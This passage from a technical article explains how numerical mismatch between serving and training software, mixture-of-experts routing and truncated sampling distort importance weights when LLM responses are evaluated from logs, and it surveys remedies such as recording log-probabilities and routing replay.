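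Similar names can refer to different quantities. In the verl training framework, a "sequence" weight is the full product of the per-token ratios. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, part of the documentation for the swift training framework, defines its "sequence-level" weight as their geometric mean. For a 1,000-token response with a total log-ratio of 5, verl's weight is 148 and swift's is 1.005.

Recent training methods use the geometric mean deliberately, for a different purpose. The best known is GSPO, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed at Alibaba and used to train its Qwen3 models. During reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses that a slightly older version of it generated. GSPO computes

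s(y) = [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)]^(1/L)

with the current model as π and the older version as μ. It then ignores the incentive to push a response's probability further once s has left a narrow range around 1. In the paper's experiments the range was 0.9997 to 1.0004. Ratios this close to 1 hardly reweight anything. They serve to detect responses on which the model has already changed too much.

Zheng and colleagues take the L-th root because otherwise a change in a few tokens could make the ratio swing wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different limits. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains search agents with a method based on GSPO, repeats both reasons. A shared limit on the root still lets the full ratio change more for longer responses. A root of 1.0004 corresponds to a full ratio of 1.04 after 100 tokens, 1.5 after 1,000 and 55 after 10,000.

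Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, likewise recommends the geometric mean only for rejecting responses, never for weighting them. Li argues that full products penalize length. In Li's example, a ratio of 1.1 per token gives 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100, so a fixed upper limit would reject the longer response. But this example isn't typical of logged data. On tokens drawn from the serving policy, the average ratio is at most 1, and the average log-ratio is below zero wherever the policies differ. The weight of a typical long response therefore shrinks towards zero, while a few rare responses with very large weights offset this in the average.

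Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, classify GSPO's ratio as biased and propose a replacement. They weight the update at each token by the exact product of ratios up to that token, with limits that widen in proportion to the square root of the token's position. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.8%, against 55.5% with GSPO. With fixed limits the exact product scored only 55.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from widening the limits. An unbiased ratio matters less in training than in evaluation, where the average of the weighted feedback is the final result.

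### How per-token errors grow

Let εₜ be the error in the computed log-probability of token t under the serving policy. The errors add up in the log-propensity, so the computed propensity is off by a factor of

exp(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_L)

and the importance weight is off by the reciprocal. If every token has the same error ε, the factor is exp(εL). An error of 0.001 nats changes a token's probability by a tenth of a percent. Over 10,000 tokens it comes to 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000.

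Random errors do less damage, but they don't cancel out, even if they are zero on average. Suppose each error is +0.02 or −0.02 with equal chances. The corresponding factors are 1.0202 and 0.9802, and their average is 1.0002, slightly more than 1. If the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Over 2,000 tokens this is 1.0002²⁰⁰⁰ = 1.49, so the average weight is 49% too high. The general formula for independent errors with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ is

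average factor = exp(Lσ² / 2)

which is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution. In the example, Lσ²/2 is 2,000 × 0.0004 / 2 = 0.4, and exp(0.4) is 1.49.

| Error in each token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.001 nats: factor | 1.11 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| Random, σ = 0.02 nats: average factor | 1.02 | 1.22 | 7.4 |
| Random, σ = 0.02 nats: one standard deviation | 1.22 | 1.9 | 7.4 |

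The last row, exp(σ√L), is the factor by which a single weight is off when its total error is one standard deviation. At 1,000 tokens the average is 22% too high, but a single weight can easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. Errors of this size are realistic, since *Relax* (2026) measured an average gap of 0.012 nats per token between the software that generated responses and the software that trained on them.

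Real differences between two policies also accumulate with length. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the log-ratio grew with the square root of the token's position, as it would if the steps were independent. But these differences don't inflate the average weight as long as the serving policy can draw every token that the target policy can. The ratio π/μ then averages exactly 1 at each step, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Zero-mean errors in the log-probabilities can inflate the average weight, because nothing keeps the average ratio at 1 when they are present.

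Random errors also reduce the effective sample size. If two policies are identical and the total error follows a normal distribution, it is

(average weight)² / (average squared weight) = exp(−Lσ²)

For 2,000 tokens and a σ of 0.02, this is exp(−0.8), or 45%. Landesberg and Narayan's test with a clone of the serving policy, described in the first section, gave 26%. On the same assumptions, that corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.16 nats in the total. Independent errors of 0.05 nats per token would produce this over 500 tokens.

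Normalizing the weights cancels a constant per-token error only if all responses have the same length, because the error then multiplies every weight by the same factor. When lengths differ, an error of 0.001 nats per token changes the relative weight of a 500-token response and a 1,500-token one by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7. If the errors make the propensities too low, the longer response gets too much weight, and the estimate shifts towards the feedback users give to long answers.

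The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because a cause that affects one token often affects its neighbours. If the errors come in runs of ten tokens that share the same value, the variance of the total is ten times as large. With a σ of 0.02 and 2,000 tokens, the average weight is then too high by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, instead of 1.49. The typical error per token is therefore not enough to predict the error in a propensity, and a developer has to compare the totals over whole responses, at the lengths that occur in the log.

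## Re-scoring logged responses on different software or hardware

Many logs hold a response's tokens but no usable log-probabilities. A developer can still re-score the response with the deployed model and its sampling settings. The result often differs from the value the serving engine would have recorded, although the two should be equal. The developer may use the wrong model or prompt. Even with the right model and prompt, different software or hardware computes slightly different logits from the same weights.

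### Mistakes in the record

Re-scoring requires the exact prompt and the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the model's weights) that served the response. Either can change without the log recording it. An operator may replace the checkpoint but keep the model's name, or edit the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation). Some chat templates insert the current date, so a prompt from June will differ if the developer rebuilds it in December. Re-scoring with the wrong prompt or checkpoint gives the propensity under a policy that never served the user, and more precise arithmetic can't correct that error.

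Such mistakes can be far larger than rounding errors. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two in a setting where an engine generates responses while other software, the trainer, updates the weights. The engine's weights can be several updates old. Let μ be the engine's probability of a sampled token and μ̂ the trainer's. Computing μ̂ with both the old and the new weights splits the gap exactly:

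ln μ̂_new − ln μ = (ln μ̂_new − ln μ̂_old) + (ln μ̂_old − ln μ)

The first bracket is the effect of outdated weights, and the second is the effect of different software. With 16-bit numbers, the software effect stayed below 0.001 nats per token, while the weights effect reached 0.15 nats per token on Qwen3-1.7B after only 11 updates. At these rates, the weights effect over 500 tokens would be 75 nats, and the software effect would be less than 0.5 nats.

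### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Rounding makes the result of a long addition depend on the order of the terms. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, because each 1 is rounded away, as in the running sums of the previous section. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format and round at the end, which makes each error much smaller. But a model performs billions of additions for every token, and errors in each layer carry over to the next.

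*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the disagreement to kernels, the routines that run on a GPU. Serving engines use kernels built for speed, and trainers often can't use the same ones. A single kernel can also give different results for the same input. Some kernels add terms in whatever order the GPU's processors finish. Others always give the same result for the same batch but divide the work differently when the engine handles more requests at once, so a token's probability can depend slightly on how busy the server was.

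Re-scoring also changes the computation. The engine generated the response one token at a time, whereas re-scoring processes all the tokens together, usually with other kernels. Large models also run on several GPUs, each of which computes part of a sum, so the total is rounded differently on four GPUs than on eight. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, found that the largest per-token gap between the engine and the trainer in a response grew as their parallel layouts became more different.

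Number formats matter most in the last step. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in a logit of 20 changes the token's odds by 13%. Quantization, which stores weights and sometimes intermediate results in 8 bits or fewer, causes larger errors. If the service ran a quantized model, re-scoring with the original 16-bit weights gives the probabilities of a noticeably different model. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the gap between an 8-bit engine and a 16-bit trainer was wider for larger mixture-of-experts models, and that using 8 bits for both removed the part of that gap due to quantization.

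In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. When the router gives two experts nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can cause a large change by altering which one it picks. Suppose the router picks the top two of three experts, and the engine computes scores of 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00. If re-scoring gives 2.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the third expert replaces the second, so a different sub-network processes the token even though the scores moved by only 0.01.

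### How large the disagreement is

Nearly all the measurements come from reinforcement learning, where an engine and a trainer compute probabilities for the same tokens with the same weights. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. They compared vLLM with FSDP, a PyTorch system that trains a model across many GPUs, on Qwen2.5-32B, a *dense* model (one without experts). Some tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

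They first suspected that vLLM was reporting the wrong probabilities, so they patched it to return the ones it samples from. They also made it compute the final layer in 32 bits. According to their 2026 presentation, these changes reduced the gap but didn't close it. The largest difference in probability was about 0.4 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and it rose to about 1.0 when the engine used 8-bit integers. Longer responses had larger maximum gaps, though a maximum over more tokens tends to be larger anyway.

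The largest gap in log-probability is a poor guide to the gap at ordinary tokens. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, the average gap for Qwen3-1.7B was small, but the most extreme tokens were off by nearly 1 nat. The paper also compared the engine's and trainer's log-probabilities for one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote with greedy decoding. They were almost identical at most positions. But after "The problem states", the engine's most likely token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon followed by two line breaks, with a probability of 0.56. The response had a propensity of 1 under greedy decoding on the engine, but re-scoring it on the trainer would give 0.

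Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured whole distributions. They took 6,000 positions from each of two models and compared the log-probabilities of the 256 most likely tokens in vLLM 0.26 and Hugging Face's Transformers, both in bfloat16:

| | Dense, 14 billion parameters | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.079 nats | 0.336 nats |
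| Gaps above 0.5 nats | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Gaps above 1 nat | 0.0001% | 1.52% |
| Largest gap | 1.00 nats | 10.47 nats |
| Shared tokens in the two top-256 lists | 99.1% | 94.9% |

Most of these 256 tokens are very unlikely to be sampled, so the gaps for sampled tokens are usually smaller. But Yu and colleagues had vLLM process each prefix in one pass and generate a single token. This leaves out any error that builds up when an engine generates a long response token by token, which may be one reason they found no gap on the dense model as extreme as the one Yao and colleagues reported.

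Routing explains much of the difference between the two columns. The two programs picked the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8.0% of positions, and on average their choices differed in 3.7 layers. At positions where they differed in seven or more layers, 3.73% of the gaps exceeded 1 nat. Where they matched in every layer, the share was still 0.47%, far above the dense model's. One possible reason is that the model also uses its internal results for earlier tokens, which may have gone through different experts in the two programs.

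Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed the IcePop training method at Ant Group, also found larger gaps in two mixture-of-experts models than in one dense model. The gaps varied more at later positions in a response and widened as training continued.

This growth suggests that the gap depends on the weights and isn't a fixed level of noise. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that the gap grew during training with Qwen3-4B-Base, a dense model. The difference between the engine's and the trainer's total log-probability for a response rose sharply around step 300, when the model's accuracy collapsed. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the gap small for much longer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training had moved the weights to a region where small numerical errors have larger effects, but did not test this directly.

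Li and colleagues found that the software effect stayed almost constant while the effect of outdated weights grew. They kept their runs to only 40 steps to avoid collapse, so their result doesn't contradict the later growth that Zhang and colleagues saw.

A deployed model's weights don't change between releases, so its gap won't grow in this way, but a figure measured on one checkpoint may be wrong for the next. The training measurements also differ from deployment because they mostly cover mathematics problems and compare an engine with a trainer, whereas a developer can often re-score on the engine that served the response. A service may also use several kinds of GPU, changing batch sizes and several engine versions while a log is being collected. The same causes produce gaps in deployment logs, but the size of those gaps has to be measured again.

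### What the disagreement does to a propensity

The same numerical error matters more for an uncertain token. Yu and colleagues express it as a shift in the log-odds:

ε = ln[μ̂ / (1 − μ̂)] − ln[μ / (1 − μ)]

μ̂ / μ = μ̂ + (1 − μ̂) × exp(ε)

Solving the first line for 1/μ gives the second. The measured spread of ε hardly depended on how confident the model was. A shift of 0.25 changes the ratio to 1.003 for a token with a re-scored probability of 0.99, to 1.14 at 0.5 and to 1.27 at 0.05. Re-scored propensities are therefore least reliable for responses with many low-probability tokens.

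The errors also have a preferred direction. The engine draws tokens from its own distribution, so it more often draws those whose probability its rounding happened to raise. Re-scoring doesn't repeat that rounding, and its log-probabilities come out too low on average. The average shortfall per token,

d = average of (ln μ − ln μ̂) over the tokens the engine drew,

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured 0.0008 nats for an unmodified vLLM engine in bfloat16. Li and colleagues measured about 0.02 nats for an engine with 8-bit weights, activations and cache.

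The average shortfall also gives a rough estimate of the random scatter. The ratio μ̂/μ averages 1 over the engine's responses, provided that re-scoring allows only responses the engine could have produced. If the total error over L tokens is close to normal, this is possible only if its variance is twice its mean, or 2Ld. For a target policy identical to the serving policy, whose true weights are all 1, using μ̂ in the denominator then gives

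median weight = exp(Ld), average weight = exp(2Ld), effective sample size = exp(−2Ld)

| 500-token responses | d = 0.0008 | d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 0.4 nats | 10 nats |
| Median weight | 1.5 | 22,000 |
| Effective sample size | 45% | practically zero |

In the 16-bit case, the average weight is about 2.2. These figures assume that all the error is in the denominator. Real errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, especially with mixture-of-experts models, so the effective sample size could be lower. An ordinary 16-bit gap would reduce the effective sample size to the 26% that Landesberg and Narayan found for their clone at a length of about 840 tokens, so disagreement between two correct programs could account for much of that loss.

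### Tokens outside the recomputed kept set

Under truncation, a small difference in logits can turn a propensity into zero, because a sampled token that was barely inside the engine's kept set may fall outside it on re-scoring. Wang and colleagues recomputed the kept set from their trainer's logits, using the engine's settings of top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. About 0.06% of sampled tokens were missing from the recomputed set.

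If such misses were independent, 26% of 500-token responses (1 − 0.9994⁵⁰⁰) and 70% of 2,000-token responses would contain at least one. Each of these responses would get a propensity of zero, although a user received it. In practice, misses probably cluster in responses where the model's token probabilities were spread over many options, so fewer responses would be affected, but each would contain several misses.

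A zero in the denominator makes the weight infinite or undefined, as with underflow. Discarding these records would bias the estimate, because long or unusually worded responses are more likely to contain a miss.

The five-token example shows how the possible repairs compare. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the top-p threshold is 0.90, exactly the total of the first three probabilities (0.50, 0.25 and 0.15). Rounding leaves the engine's total just below the threshold, so the engine also keeps the fourth token, which has probability 0.07. The total in re-scoring is just above the threshold, so the recomputed set has only the first three tokens.

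| Kept set used in re-scoring | First token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | 0.556 | 0 |
| Recomputed, with the sampled token forced in | 0.556 | 0.072 |
| Saved by the engine | 0.515 | 0.072 |

The saved set gives the right answer for both tokens, apart from rounding in the probabilities. Wang and colleagues forced the sampled token into the set, which gives the right answer here for the fourth token but not for the first. With their method, the set depends on which token the engine drew, and the values for the four tokens add up to 1.07, so they aren't a probability distribution.

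The error in the first token is easy to overlook because 0.556 is a plausible value. In this example, the engine draws the fourth token only 7% of the time, so for each miss there are about 13 steps where the kept sets differ but both contain the sampled token. If only re-scoring keeps the fourth token, there is no miss at all. A miss rate of 0.06% could therefore mean that the kept sets differ at 1% to 2% of positions. Each error without a miss is about 0.075 nats in this example. Eight such errors in random directions would add up to roughly 0.2 nats over 500 tokens, which is much less serious than a false zero.

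If the recomputed set lacks several tokens, adding only the sampled token leaves it incomplete. Top-k, top-p and min-p never keep a token while excluding a more likely one, so a better repair also adds every token that ranks above the sampled one. Either repair can hide a mistake in the settings, because a wrong top-p threshold can also leave the sampled token outside the recomputed set. A developer should count how often this happens before making repairs.

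Saving the kept set takes at most 20 token ids per step with top-k 20, but top-p alone can keep thousands of tokens when probability is spread widely across the vocabulary. Saving the set also removes all rounding error at positions where the engine kept only one token, because that token's processed probability is exactly 1 whatever logits the re-scoring software computes. This was the case at 60% of positions in the 9-billion-parameter model discussed earlier.

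According to Wang and colleagues' survey, some training frameworks can reuse the engine's kept set (TRL's asynchronous trainer, slime, prime-rl and SkyRL), while others can recompute it (NeMo-RL and Unsloth). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight model, describes saving the kept set during sampling and applying it to the model in training.

### Which probability belongs in the denominator

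The denominator should be the probability that the engine used when it drew the token, even if the re-scored value comes from more precise arithmetic. Suppose the log holds the engine's μ, and the developer computes the target policy's probability on other software, which gives π̂. For one prompt, μ cancels as before, and the estimator's average is

Σ π̂(y) × r(y)

This is exactly the value of the target policy as the re-scoring software would run it. Users are unlikely to notice the difference between that version and the deployed one, since both are the same model with different rounding. With a re-scored denominator μ̂, the average is instead

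Σ π̂(y) × [μ(y) / μ̂(y)] × r(y)

The extra factor doesn't cancel, and it can be very large for some responses.

The recorded value is right even though the engine's probabilities vary with batch size. The cancellation holds for each batch separately, as long as the batch can affect the feedback only through the response. Re-scoring normally can't recreate the batch, because the log doesn't include which other requests the engine was handling.

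Re-scoring both policies can be better when the target policy is nearly identical to the serving policy, because the same software makes nearly the same errors in both and most of them cancel in the ratio. If the target is an exact copy, every weight is exactly 1. Using the engine's value in the denominator would be unbiased but would reduce the effective sample size to 45% in the 16-bit example. Less of the error cancels as the models differ more, and cancellation is not guaranteed for a different architecture or a quantized version. A developer with recorded values can compute the estimate both ways to see whether the choice matters.

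Both choices of denominator can fail in training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared them with VeXact, an engine built to match FSDP's probabilities bit for bit. With VeXact, Qwen3-1.7B kept a training reward of about 0.93. With vLLM, the reward eventually collapsed to nearly zero when the denominators were recomputed, and fell to about 0.4 when they were vLLM's recorded values.

The study attributes the second failure to the weight updates. They improve the model as the trainer computes it, but part of the improvement disappears when the engine runs the new weights. Evaluation doesn't update weights, so this problem doesn't arise, and the argument for recorded denominators still holds.

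### Why truncated importance weights don't restore the propensity

The usual repair in training is *truncated importance sampling*, which Yao and colleagues introduced for this problem. The trainer multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its own probability to the engine's, up to a limit C:

min(μ̂ / μ, C)

(The truncation here is a limit on the weight and has nothing to do with the kept set.) Without the limit, this ratio would simply replace the wrong denominator with the right one:

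(π̂ / μ̂) × (μ̂ / μ) = π̂ / μ

The method thus requires the engine's recorded probability, which goes directly into the denominator. A developer who has only re-scored values can't use the method.

The limit then biases the weights, as verl's cap does. Suppose the engine gives two tokens probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, and re-scoring gives 0.90 and 0.10. The exact ratios are 0.9375 and 2.5, which average 1 over the engine's draws. Setting C = 2 reduces the second ratio to 2, and the average falls to 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98. The product of the limited ratios over 100 such tokens would average 0.13 instead of 1.

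Trainers accept this bias because the exact ratios can vary too much to be usable. On a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues' measurements imply an average squared ratio of at least 22.9 per token. If the ratio averages about 1, the effective sample size is roughly 4% of the number of tokens, even when each token is corrected separately. A few extreme tokens cause nearly all of this reduction. For whole responses, Li and Liu (2025) show that the variance of exact weights can grow exponentially with length.

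Yao and colleagues found that limiting the ratio improved training of the 32-billion-parameter model and kept training stable with 8-bit engines, but it didn't always help a 1.5-billion-parameter model with smaller gaps. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, combining this limit with a rule that rejects whole responses with large gaps came close to VeXact's results. IcePop ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. All of these methods prevent a few bad tokens from dominating an update, but they would leave an evaluation biased.

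The correction is also incomplete because it works token by token, while a propensity has to include every step of the response. Yu and colleagues note that the ratio corrects the distribution of the next token but not the probability of reaching that point.

### Avoiding the disagreement, and what it costs

The remedy that needs the fewest resources is to record the processed log-probability of each token when the engine draws it. This takes four bytes per token in float32 and removes the need to re-score responses under the serving policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the probabilities returned by its engine to measure how far the model has moved from the one that generated the data. But the operator has to turn on the right reporting mode in advance, so this doesn't help with older logs.

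If an existing log lacks these values, the next best choice is to re-score it on the same engine. The developer should match the engine's version, GPU type, number formats, quantized weights and parallel layout. This requires keeping the old software and sometimes the old hardware, or at least recording enough to rebuild the setup. Even with an identical setup, the probabilities can differ from those of the original run, because re-scoring processes the response in one pass and groups requests into different batches.

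Mixture-of-experts models can also use *routing replay*, which records the experts that the engine picked and makes the re-scoring run use them. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) keeps the engine's choice of experts but lets the trainer compute how much weight each one gets:

gᵢ = Iᵢ × exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ Iⱼ × exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the trainer's router score for expert i, and Iᵢ is 1 if the engine selected that expert and 0 otherwise. This formula has the same form as a softmax over a saved kept set. In the earlier example, replay keeps the first two experts, whose scores of 2.00 and 1.00 give weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The engine's weights were 0.729 and 0.271, so each replayed weight differs by only 0.002.

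*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls the method the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for stable reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek has used it since an early 2025 version of its V3 model. But the recorded choices take up much more space than the tokens. A model that picks 8 experts in each of 48 expert layers makes 384 choices per token, which take 384 bytes at one byte each, while the token's id takes four. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training framework that gets the choices from SGLang, likewise says that replaying them takes little work but carrying them takes a lot.

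To compute a propensity, the recorded routing choices should cover the prompt as well as the response, because every response token depends on how the model processed the prompt. These choices apply only to the serving policy, so a target policy with different weights has to use its own router. Replaying the choices does nothing for dense models, and in mixture-of-experts models it does not remove ordinary rounding differences.

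The most thorough remedy is to make both programs compute exactly the same numbers. In *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the teams behind vLLM and TorchTitan, a PyTorch training framework, did this for Qwen3 1.7B. They checked every kernel used to compute the model's logits and gave both programs versions whose results don't depend on batch size. The divergence between the two programs was then exactly zero throughout training, and the model reached a higher reward than with mismatched kernels.

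The run was 2.4 times slower than the ordinary version and covered only one small model on a single machine, without the compiler vLLM normally uses for speed. Each program still had its own copy of the model's code, so a small change to either copy could bring the mismatch back.

Matched kernels can't repair old logs, because the engine must have used them when it generated the response. For a chatbot, part of the slowdown would therefore affect live traffic. An operator could limit this by serving a small random share of conversations with matched kernels and using only those for evaluation. However, recording processed log-probabilities gives the right denominator for all conversations with much less overhead. Matched kernels are mainly useful when the developer also needs the target policy's probabilities to match those of its deployed version exactly, or wants to re-score a response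 later without losing precision.

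## Responses that truncated sampling could not have produced

The inverse propensity estimator can be badly wrong even if every logged propensity is exact. A serving policy that truncates gives many responses a probability of zero, and the target policy may produce some of them, which breaks the support condition from the first section. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the resulting bias remains no matter how many records the developer collects.

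### What the estimator converges to

Call a response reachable if the serving policy gives it a positive probability. For one prompt, μ cancels as before, but the sum covers only the reachable responses:

E[w r] = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y), summing over reachable responses

The target's true value has the same terms plus those for the unreachable responses. The bias is therefore minus the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over everything unreachable. Setting all the feedback to 1 gives the average weight:

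E[w] = Σ π(y | x), summing over reachable responses = F

F is the *reachable share*, the probability that the target policy produces a response the serving policy could also have produced. The average weight is 1 only if F is 1.

Suppose the target policy opens a response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. The serving policy can open with either, but at the next step its kept set holds 90% of the target's probability after A and only 30% after B. The reachable responses therefore have total target probability F = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Reachable responses that open with A have reward 1, those that open with B have reward 0, and the unreachable responses have an average reward of 0.4. The target's value is 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.61, but the estimator converges to 0.45.

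The estimator in effect gives every unreachable response a feedback of zero, so the estimate depends on how the developer codes the feedback, which it should not. Coding a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0 amounts to assuming that users would have disliked all the unreachable responses, while coding them as 0 and −1 amounts to assuming that users would have liked them all. In the example, the estimate under the second coding is 0.15 × (−1) = −0.15, which is 0.85 on the original scale, compared with 0.45 under the first coding from the same logs.

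Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect when they trained policies with the plain estimator on image classification and credit-card data. Moving the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 made the learned policies much worse. Sachdeva and colleagues also give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which one policy is worth −0.1 and another −0.7. If the worse policy makes unsupported choices 60% of the time and each earns −1, the estimator omits their −0.6 contribution and values both policies at −0.1.

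### How much of the target is out of reach

The serving policy can produce a long response only if every token is in its kept set. If an untruncated target puts 99% of its probability on that set at each of 500 steps, F is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, so only about 0.7% of responses sampled from the target could have appeared in the logs.

| Target's probability inside the kept set, per step | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
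|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.0000002% |
| 0.97 | 5% | 0.00002% | practically zero |

With F at 0.7%, a target whose responses all earn about 0.8 gets an estimate of about 0.005.

Real responses differ in how much probability they leave outside the kept set, and this can make F much larger than the average kept mass suggests. If half of the logged 500-token responses have a kept mass of 0.999 at every step and the other half 0.981, the average is 0.99, but F for the same model without truncation is (0.606 + 0.00007) / 2, or 30%. Nearly all of the reachable responses come from the first half, where the model is more confident, as it might be with code or standard answers, and almost none are open-ended writing.

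In this case the average weight is a good estimate of F, because each weight is a product of kept masses and so lies between 0 and 1. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the upper bound of 1 for single tokens under top-k sampling. For n independent records, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average is off by more than ε to 2 exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 records, the probability of an error above 0.02 is less than 0.1%.

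A target with different weights is harder to handle because its importance weights have no such limit. Sachdeva and colleagues prove a similar bound that also depends on the smallest propensity the serving policy gives to anything it can produce. That propensity was at least 0.01 in their experiments but could be 10⁻²⁰⁰ for a long response, which would make the bound useless. A developer can instead estimate F without user feedback by generating fresh responses from the target and checking each token against the serving policy's kept set. The fraction of responses whose tokens all pass is an unbiased estimate of F, apart from the rounding misses described in the previous section, and its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 responses.

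A different model can also lose a large part of F at a single step. Suppose the new model opens 40% of its responses with a phrase whose first token the old model ranked 50th. If the service used top-k with k = 20, all of those responses are missing, no matter how closely the two models agree on later tokens. These are the responses in which the new model does something new, and they are often the reason for the evaluation.

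Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it can produce only one response per prompt. If the target gives that response an average log-probability of −0.2 nats per token over 500 tokens, F is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing estimators for ranked lists all fail badly on logs from deterministic policies because they rely on randomness in the logging policy.

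### Why dividing by the average weight hides the gap

Normalizing the weights, as described in the section on long responses, amounts to dividing the estimate by the average weight. This removes the most visible sign of missing support. Let V_in be the target's average feedback on reachable responses and V_out its average on the others. Then

true value: V = F × V_in + (1 − F) × V_out

plain estimate: F × V_in

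after dividing by the average weight: V_in

The normalized estimate is on a believable scale even if F is 0.7%, and recoding the feedback no longer changes the conclusion. But it still contains no information about V_out. Its error is

V_in − V = (1 − F) × (V_in − V_out)

so it is right only if F is 1 or the unreachable responses would have earned the same feedback as the reachable ones. In the example, it gives 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is about as far above the true 0.61 as the plain estimate is below it.

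We have no general reason to expect the same feedback on responses that truncated sampling could not have produced as on those it could. Operators truncate because unlikely tokens are often mistakes, which would lower V_out. However, a better model may also use words to which the old model gave low probability, which would raise V_out.

Which estimator is more accurate depends on how tokens outside the kept set affect the feedback. In the earlier example, with a kept mass of 0.97 at each of 100 steps, any such token reduced the feedback to 0, so the plain estimate of 0.048 was correct and dividing by the average weight would have wrongly raised it to 1. If those tokens had been harmless, the true value would have been 1 and the plain estimate far too low. A developer who normalizes should therefore report the average weight next to the result.

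### When the target policy is truncated too

The candidate model will usually sample with truncation too, so its kept set also matters. In the five-token example with T = 1, top-p at 0.92 keeps the first four tokens. If a candidate model gives the same five tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.06, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.20, and samples with top-k at k = 3, it keeps the first, third and fifth.

| Token | Serving policy | Target policy | Weight |
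|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.515 | 0.444 | 0.86 |
| Second | 0.258 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.155 | 0.333 | 2.16 |
| Fourth | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0.222 | never logged |

The second and fourth tokens make up 33% of the log and get a weight of zero. This wastes data but is correct, because the target never produces those tokens, so their feedback has no bearing on its value. The fifth token causes the bias, because the target produces it 22% of the time and the log never contains it. The average weight is 0.778, which is again the reachable share.

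Both effects grow with response length. If the serving policy puts 1% of its probability outside the target's kept set at each step, only about 660 of 100,000 logged 500-token responses have a weight above zero. If the target also puts 1% outside the serving policy's kept set at each step, the serving policy could have produced only about 0.7% of the target's 500-token responses.

The bias disappears if the serving policy's kept set always contains the target's. For two versions of the same model, a developer can often arrange this. Logs collected with top-p at 0.95 can be used to evaluate top-p at 0.90, but not the reverse. They also cover a lower temperature, because with temperature applied first a lower value can only shrink a top-p set. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, so logs with k = 20 cover any temperature with k up to 20. (All of this assumes equal penalties and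 masks.)

Tighter settings still discard data quickly. If 0.5% of the serving policy's probability lies outside the target's set at each step, about 8% of 500-token records remain, and their weights average 12.

When two models have different weights, neither model's set of kept tokens reliably contains the other's. Even a small update can swap the 20th and 21st most likely tokens. The developer therefore has to measure F, even if both models use identical settings.

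### Serving some traffic without truncation

The only remedy that recovers the original target's value from users' feedback, without further assumptions, is to collect logs in which nothing is unreachable. An operator can assign a random share α of conversations to an untruncated version of the serving policy. A developer can use those conversations alone, or pool all of them with the propensity

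(1 − α) × μ(y | x) + α × μ_full(y | x)

where μ_full is the deployed model at the same temperature without truncation. Every response now has a positive probability, provided no mask forbids it.

A response outside the kept sets can come only from the untruncated share of traffic, α, so when α is 1%, the response's propensity is a hundredth of what it would be with no truncation at all. If F is small, nearly all the useful evidence comes from that 1%. Users in that share also see the implausible tokens that truncation was meant to remove. If the target is the deployed model without truncation, the untruncated share is already an A/B test of it and no weights are needed.

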